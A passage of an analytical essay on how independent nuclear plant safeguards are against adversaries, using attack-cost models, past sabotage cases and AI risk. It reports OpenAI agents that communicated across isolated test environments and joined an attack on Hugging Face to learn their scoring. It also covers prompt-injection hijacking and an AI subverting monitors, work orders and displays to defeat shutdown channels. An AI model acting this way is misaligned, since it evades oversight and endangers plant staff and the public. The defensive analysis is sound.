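Copies of a single model may also cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into one such case by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to the summary, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) communicated in July 2026 despite working in separate test environments meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from one model, and a second OpenAI model accounted for roughly 5%.

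A plant that had several copies of a model check one another should therefore count them as one channel against any flaw or aim in the model itself. Let p be the probability that the model has such a flaw, which makes every copy fail, and q the probability that a copy of a sound model slips up by chance. If these slips are independent, then:

P(all n copies fail) = p + (1 − p)qⁿ

Suppose the chance of a shared failure, p, is 1 in 100, and each copy's chance of a random slip, q, is 1 in 10. One copy fails about 10.9% of the time, three copies fail together about 1.1% of the time, and ten copies about 1.0%. Extra copies make it unlikely that all of them slip at once, but they cannot bring the chance of joint failure below p. Separate computers and accounts would not change p either, and in July they did not even stop the agents from working together.

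The agents most often joined the attack to learn how their test was scored, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, so the incident is not evidence of a long-term plot.

### How an AI would differ from a human attacker

A plant's security plans assume attackers who arrive after it is built. An AI could influence the plant much earlier. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes proposed uses from design to maintenance. The same model might help engineers size a pump, draft its test procedure and later decide whether an odd reading matters. Each document could look reasonable to the specialist who checked it, even though only the model had processed all of them.

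An AI's speed would probably matter more in the office than in the reactor, where water still takes time to boil away. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents act and produce outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model cannot pursue hidden aims. It notes that if AI helps to write the monitors and logs that will later oversee AI, an adversarial model can attack the oversight from within.

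An AI could also pursue a plan over a long time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks, and a model does not back out from fear or tell a friend what it is planning. Keeping to a plan for years is harder because plants and suppliers replace their models often, and a model that starts each job without any memory of the last one would have to leave itself notes or arrive at the same plan again. Defenders can look for such notes, but a flaw that the model has already put into a drawing or a procedure will remain after the model is replaced.

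An AI can use persuasion to gain some influence over people who have access it lacks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists manipulation by a model's outputs, time pressure and too much trust in automation among the predictable ways human oversight can fail. Plant staff have some protection because they can consult written procedures and colleagues, but they may be easier to persuade when the procedure is ambiguous and the AI has been right many times before.

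An AI needs people or robots to do physical work, but if it writes the work orders, it may not need to persuade anyone, because technicians follow hundreds of routine instructions without asking where they came from. An instruction to close the wrong valve would look routine unless someone checked it against a source the AI had not written.

### A misaligned model or a hijacked tool

An AI assistant may recommend a dangerous change because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its developers did not intend, or because outsiders have hijacked a sound model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025) that attackers can manipulate AI tools into bypassing safety measures. One method is prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material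 the model reads.

If the model is misaligned, every copy is suspect and reinstalling it won't help, so the plant needs a different model or none. If outsiders have hijacked it, a fresh copy that has not seen the planted instructions may well notice the dangerous change. A fresh copy loses this advantage if all the copies read the same maintenance manual, because one sentence inserted there can reach them all.

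Hijacking is the more immediate concern because it needs only human attackers, who already exist. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acknowledged in June 2026 that hackers had attacked nuclear plants, according to NDTV. Hijacking also fits the existing rules better, because the design basis threat can try to describe a human attacker's abilities. An operator who sees a strange recommendation may not know whether hijacking caused it, but limiting what the tool can change helps in either case.

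### AI in nuclear and other critical plants

Suppliers offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 American reactors in 2026, and the operators of most reactors accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The most widely available tool is NIVA, an assistant that the startup Atomic Canyon developed with three industry organisations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that it combines public NRC documents with the industry's operating records and corrective procedures. Its first functions help staff find technical knowledge and learn from past events, and a troubleshooting function is in development.

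Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that companies are also adding AI to the simulators in which operators train. Simulators don't control the reactor, but operators learn from them what an emergency looks like. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a much more ambitious plan in July 2026, for AI to control reactors from design to decommissioning.

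CISA and its partners say that language models in other critical industries run mainly on business networks, sometimes using data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models operate closer to the machinery, and some industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained ones to detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state.

### What regulators and security agencies advise

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Using AI to help design or maintain a safety system falls in a group where failure is serious but people have time to check the output, so these uses need a robust verification process. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms fall in the most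 demanding group, because people may not be able to check the output in time. For some functions, the regulators think the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

The regulators recommend putting the simplest possible technology alongside an AI so that the AI's unknown failures do not cause harm. They also note that an AI used at several plants could fail at all of them from a common cause, which is relevant to an assistant offered to almost the whole American fleet. They do not say how to quantify the risk, so their scheme gives analysts no failure probability to enter in a risk model.

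The three regulators' paper is not binding guidance. The NRC has since reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps to fill.

The security agencies are blunter. CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries in all say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Their reason is reliability, since a model may invent plausible but false information. They also recommend that operators:

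- send data out to the AI, preferably over one-way connections, without giving it standing access to the plant network;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop;
- train staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

Experts at a Nuclear Energy Agency exercise reached similar conclusions about AI that monitors a plant for anomalies. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the experts wanted diverse and redundant barriers for high-stakes decisions and suggested checking the AI's output with fixed rules or physics models. Such a check does not depend on the AI's training, but it will miss false readings if it uses the same sensor data.

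This advice should keep AI out of the automatic decision to trip a reactor. It protects less well against AI recommendations that people carry out. For example, data could leave the plant over a one-way link, an AI outside could recommend a new calibration, and a technician could apply it at the plant. The AI would then have changed the plant without anyone breaking a hardware rule. The technician is a safeguard only if they can work out the right calibration without the AI.

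### The sceptics' case

Many people in the industry would consider this scenario remote. An expert quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) said the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) described adoption as in its early stages, with pilot projects and limited deployment. American plants have adopted AI assistants quickly since then, but an assistant that searches documents cannot block a reactor trip.

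Sceptics can also point to the models' weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that models that excelled on difficult tests still failed at some basic tasks and struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. A control room in an emergency would present many such interfaces and problems.

A subtler argument is that AI failures may be too erratic to resemble an attack. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which pushes the result the same way every time, and variance, which differs from one run to the next. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of variance became. Redundancy works well against that kind of error. If a plant averages the results of n copies whose variations are independent, then:

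average squared error = bias² + variance/n

If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging five copies reduces the total error to 0.2 + 0.8/5, or 36% of the original. A hidden aim would appear in the bias, which averaging does not reduce.

This is somewhat encouraging, but erratic agents can still be dangerous in large numbers, because only one of several hundred attempts has to succeed. The July agents also worked together for days. Models have improved since the safety report appeared in February, so arguments based on their current weaknesses soon become outdated.

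The sceptics' argument is stronger when it rests on access. There is no public sign that any AI can alter a power reactor's protection system, and without such access even a very capable model would have to work through people or break in. But access depends on what plants choose to connect to AI and delegate to it, and those choices are changing. A troubleshooting assistant would give AI more influence than a document search tool does, because its advice would affect which equipment technicians open, adjust or bypass.

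## What the cases have in common: independence measured by what an adversary can reach

How much harm a troubleshooting assistant could do depends on which safeguards it could affect together. The same applies to most of the earlier cases, where the safeguards looked separate but shared something that somebody could often reach.

| Case | Safeguards that seemed independent | What they shared | Who could reach it | What stopped the failure |
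|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27 programs of 1986 | Separately written versions of one program | The same hard parts of the problem | Anyone who could choose the input | Majority voting, usually |
| Natanz, first attack | Isolation valves, pressure relief and operators' screens | The main controllers | Whoever could alter the controllers' software | Nothing at the plant; the malicious code ended each attack itself |
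| Petro Rabigh | The plant's ordinary controls and its safety controllers | A network and an engineering workstation | Intruders from the office network | Bugs in the intruders' software |
| Doel 4 | Separate machines in the technical area | Staff access | An employee or subcontractor, according to prosecutors | An automatic shutdown, too late for the turbine |
| South Korean control cable | Redundant safety channels | Cable with a forged test result | An employee of the testing institute | A tip-off, before any accident |
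| XZ Utils | Different versions of Linux | One compression library | One of its maintainers | A programmer who looked into slow logins |
| UK EPR, original design | Two computer-based protection systems | A common origin and some components | Possibly a supplier, or anyone able to rewrite both | Regulators, before construction |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | About 1,200 agents in separate test environments | Mostly one model, and a way to communicate | The agents themselves | Separation did not stop them |

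The table has no rows for the NRC's diversity rule, the design basis threat or the bioterrorism assessment because each is a way of deciding in advance which failures to guard against.

A second, differently built safety channel did not stop any of the deliberate acts in the table. At Doel the reactor's protection worked, but nobody had attacked it. These cases are weaker evidence against diversity than they seem, because an attack that a backup defeats may never become public.

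### How the cases differ

The students in 1986 made the same mistakes by accident, and anyone with enough test inputs could find those mistakes. The Korean forger acted deliberately but did not need the cable to fail. The attackers at Natanz and Petro Rabigh wanted to defeat the protection and tried to hide what they had done, so ordinary tests were much less likely to reveal it.

The attackers also needed different kinds of access. Whoever was behind XZ Utils could work entirely over the internet, while the saboteur at Doel had to turn a valve by hand. Fixed circuits would hinder only the XZ Utils attacker, and a better badge system would hinder only the saboteur.

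In some cases, such as the Korean cable, the danger was that protection would not act when needed. In others, such as Natanz and Doel, someone used a safety device to cause the damage. Independent channels help mainly against the first danger, because an adversary has to defeat all of them to block protection but may need only one to misuse a safety device.

The IAEA's guidance on computer security for nuclear control systems ranks a function that somebody has altered without anyone noticing as the worst result of a compromise. A function that behaves unexpectedly in ways operators can see ranks as less serious than that, but worse than one that simply fails. The guidance also warns that a single cyberattack might affect several channels of a reactor's protection system, or diverse protection systems, at the same time.

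### Two meanings of independence

An adversary's reach is the set of components, people, tools and information that it can alter with the resources it has. Two channels are independent relative to that adversary if nothing it can afford to alter, alone or in combination, defeats both. Let b be the adversary's budget, which may stand for money, skill or time, and let c(A, B) be the cost of the cheapest set of alterations that defeats both channel A and channel B. The channels are independent relative to the adversary if:

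c(A, B) > b

Reliability engineers usually mean something else. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2021), in *ICT Security and Independence*, a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, give the mathematical definition. Two events are independent if the probability of one is the same whether or not the other occurs:

P(B | A) = P(B)

This definition concerns how often failures coincide. It does not depend on who might cause them.

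Either kind of independence can hold without the other. The accidental faults of an electric pump and a steam-driven pump may be independent, but anyone who bribes a technician with access to both can disable them. Two trip breakers whose mechanisms both lack lubrication, like those at Salem, are likely to fail together. But an intruder who can alter only software cannot make the mechanisms stick, so the breakers may well be independent relative to that intruder.

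The breakers also show why independence from an adversary's reach cannot replace independence from random common-cause failure. An intruder who knew that both breakers were stuck would only have to cause an event that required a trip, without having to disable the breakers.

If independence is measured by what an adversary can reach, a claim that two channels are independent is incomplete unless it specifies the adversary. A hacker on another continent may be unable to reach both channels, while the contractor who calibrates them can.

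### Published definitions

Littlewood and Strigini quote a definition from work on encryption, in which two methods are independent if compromising one provides no information that makes the other easier to compromise. They object that it leaves out other causes of joint failure, such as shared sensors. The definition is still useful because it covers an attacker who learns a skill on one channel and applies it to the next, which a list of shared parts would miss.

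The IAEA also applies defence in depth to computer security, and recommends independent and diverse measures so that one vulnerability does not let an attacker through several layers. It advises plants to group computers into security zones, but warns that a badly chosen zone could give an attacker access to several critical functions at once, because they share the zone.

Onshus and colleagues offer a more practical list of what to look for:

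- One system needs another in order to work.
- A failure in one system spreads to another.
- Several systems contain the same component or software.
- Systems stand in one place, where the same surroundings or the same people can affect them.

An adversary could use any of these dependencies. In Norway's offshore industry, Onshus and colleagues found that control and safety systems commonly shared things such as operator stations, configuration tools and clocks. They concluded that the industry had not adequately documented its systems' independence, because systematic analyses of these dependencies were generally missing. One popular method of risk analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of successive layers, which assumes that β is zero, but analysts had not verified that assumption. An industry that has not checked its layers for accidental dependencies has probably not checked them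 for deliberate ones either.

### From attack graphs to costs

Analysts can use attack trees to calculate independence under this definition. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the steps that would achieve it, joined by "and" where the attacker needs all of them and by "or" where one is enough. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe fault trees as a special case in which the attacker is nature. Security analysts can therefore reuse the minimal combinations they find for target sets and give each item a cost instead of a probability.

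An attack graph shows how each successful step in an attack makes others possible. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) uses such graphs to count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need. In its example, an outsider could take over two computers in turn with a single flaw, because both ran the same login service. Restricting who could connect to that service on the first computer raised the count to two. Diversifying the login software after that would not have raised it further, because the attacker could take a route that used the software only once.

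Diversity in the wrong place can even make an attack easier. In *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) imagine two web servers that can both reach an important storage server. If the web servers run different software, an attacker can get through by finding a flaw in either product.

Counting flaws treats them all as equally hard to find and use. *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) instead scores each protection by the effort needed to defeat it and looks for the way to disable a vital piece of equipment that takes the least total effort, counting a shared protection only once. If two sensors stand behind separate fences that each take 3 units of effort to cross, an attacker needs 6 units to reach both, but only 3 if one fence surrounds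 both sensors.

When the method was tried on a realistic water supply network, the easiest way to disable a pump's control took an effort of 6. Extra sensors and control programs raised this to 15, because the attacker then had to break into two sites instead of one. However, three of the control programs were behind the same fence, lock and patrol, so an attacker who had spent 6 to reach one of them could reach the other two with no further effort.

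*Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that if every component is equally hard to compromise, the method gives the smallest number of components that would have to fail together to stop the system. A safety engineer would also want to know this number.

### Three ways to shut down a reactor

Suppose that a plant can shut down its reactor through a digital protection channel, a hardwired backup or manual action by the operators. An adversary could attack five things, with these invented costs in arbitrary units:

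| Target | Cost | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering workstation | 2 | Digital channel |
| Operators' displays | 2 | Manual action |
| Backup's cabinet | 6 | Hardwired backup |
| Sensors that all three use | 4 | All three |
| Maintenance crew | 5 | Hardwired backup and manual action |

Defeating the three separately takes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 units of effort. Using the workstation and the crew takes 2 + 5 = 7. Using the sensors alone takes 4, so it is the easiest way to defeat all three.

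An engineer who worried about software bugs might add a second digital channel with different software. This could make an accidental failure of the digital equipment much less likely, but the easiest attack would still take 4 units of effort because the new channel would use the same sensors.

The plant could instead give the backup its own sensors and leave the digital channel and the operators on the old ones. If the new sensors also took 4 units of effort to falsify, falsifying both sets would take 8, so the adversary would use the workstation and the crew instead, which takes 7. If the plant also had separate crews for the backup and the displays, and corrupting each took 5, no single crew could defeat two of the three. The easiest attack would then take 8.

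| Design | Cost of the cheapest total defeat | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | Shared sensors |
| Second digital channel with different software | 4 | Shared sensors |
| Separate sensors for the backup | 7 | Workstation and crew |
| Separate sensors and separate crews | 8 | Both sets of sensors; or workstation, displays and backup's sensors |

The order of the improvements matters. If the plant separated the crews first, the cheapest attack would still cost 4 until the plant dealt with the sensors. Once it has done both, each of the cheapest attacks includes the backup's sensors, so these are the next thing to protect. Raising the cost of attacking them from 4 to 6 would raise the cost of the cheapest attack to 9.

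In the last design, an adversary with a budget of 7 could defeat any two of the three channels but not all three. No pair would be independent relative to that adversary, yet the plant could still shut down. Analysts should therefore check the channels in pairs and also calculate the budget an adversary would need to defeat all of them.

None of these improvements prevents forced trips. If the digital channel can trip the reactor by itself, an adversary can cause a spurious trip through the workstation for 2 in every design. The second digital channel might make this slightly easier because it gives the adversary another way in.

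### The same plant with an AI inside

The costs are lower for an adversary that already has access. Suppose an AI assistant's job includes editing the control programs on the workstation and preparing the operators' displays. Altering either would then cost it nothing. If it also wrote the crews' instructions, misleading a crew might cost 1 instead of 5.

| Design | Outsider | AI with the workstation and displays | AI that also writes the crews' instructions |
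|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Separate sensors for the backup | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Separate sensors and separate crews | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The two improvements that double the effort an outsider needs do nothing against this AI. It has already defeated the digital channel and manual action, so it only has to carry out the easiest attack on the backup. Separate crews don't help if both follow instructions from the same model.

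Restricting the AI's access would do more. If people prepared the displays and wrote the crews' instructions, the easiest attack on the last design would take the AI 6 units of effort, 2 for the displays and 4 for the backup's sensors. This would require no new equipment, but the plant would lose some of the work it wanted the AI to do.

AI could also reduce the effort outsiders need by supplying skills they lack. This would probably affect the workstation and displays more than the backup's cabinet, which someone still has to alter by hand. The effect on the sensors depends on how they are recalibrated. If technicians can do this over a network, the 4 may soon be much too high. One simple check is to set the effort for everything software can alter to zero and see how much remains.

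### How far to trust the result

The costs are guesses, and some conclusions depend on them more than others. The second digital channel adds nothing as long as the shared sensors cost no more than 7 to attack, so that conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The benefit of separate crews is much more sensitive to error. If corrupting the shared crew cost 6 instead of 5, the attack through the workstation and crew would already cost 8, and separating the crews would gain nothing. A plant should try other plausible costs before it spends money based on one set.

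Published estimates of how hard protections are to defeat are not much firmer. Barrère and colleagues rate the skill, tools and time needed to defeat each protection on scales from 1 to 3, then multiply the ratings. The highest time rating covers anything that takes half an hour or more, so two years of work on XZ Utils would get the same time rating as an afternoon spent picking a lock. Multiplying the ratings also makes the scores look more precise than they are. A protection that scores 18 is probably harder to defeat than one that scores 6, but there is little reason to think it is three times as hard.

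The cost of getting past several obstacles also isn't always the sum of the lowest costs for each one. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A forged badge costs $100 but opens both. Choosing the cheapest method for each obstacle costs $110 in total, which is more than the badge.

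The plant's two sets of sensors could have the same problem if they are the same model. An adversary who has worked out how to falsify one set might need only 1 more unit of effort to falsify the other. Falsifying both would then take 5 units instead of 8, and most of the benefit of separating them would disappear. The backup's sensors should therefore be of a different kind as well as separate.

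*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, so no known method is fast in every case. This may matter little in practice, since Barrère and colleagues handled networks with thousands of components in seconds, and more overlap between protections made their calculations faster.

Missing information is a more serious limitation, as it is for any worst-case model. Even if every cost in the example were right, an overlooked route might have a lower one, so the figure of 8 would be only an upper bound on the cost of total defeat. The method is therefore better at disproving independence than at proving it. One low-cost route shows that two channels are not independent, but failing to find one may just mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

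Searching more thoroughly for shared dependencies also creates a risk. The IAEA notes that source code or network diagrams can help adversaries get past a system's protections. A complete map of dependencies, including how hard each one is to compromise, would help them more because it would show them the easiest attack. The plant could divide the map among several teams, but at least a few people would still have to see all of it. A team that knew only about the sensors would not notice that the sensor supplier also trained the maintenance crew.

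AI complicates this choice. A model could probably trace shared parts through thousands of drawings and contracts faster than the staff, and find some they would miss. But doing so would also give it a list of parts to attack. If a plant's safeguards must hold against such a model, the staff may have to map the shared parts without its help and accept a less complete map.
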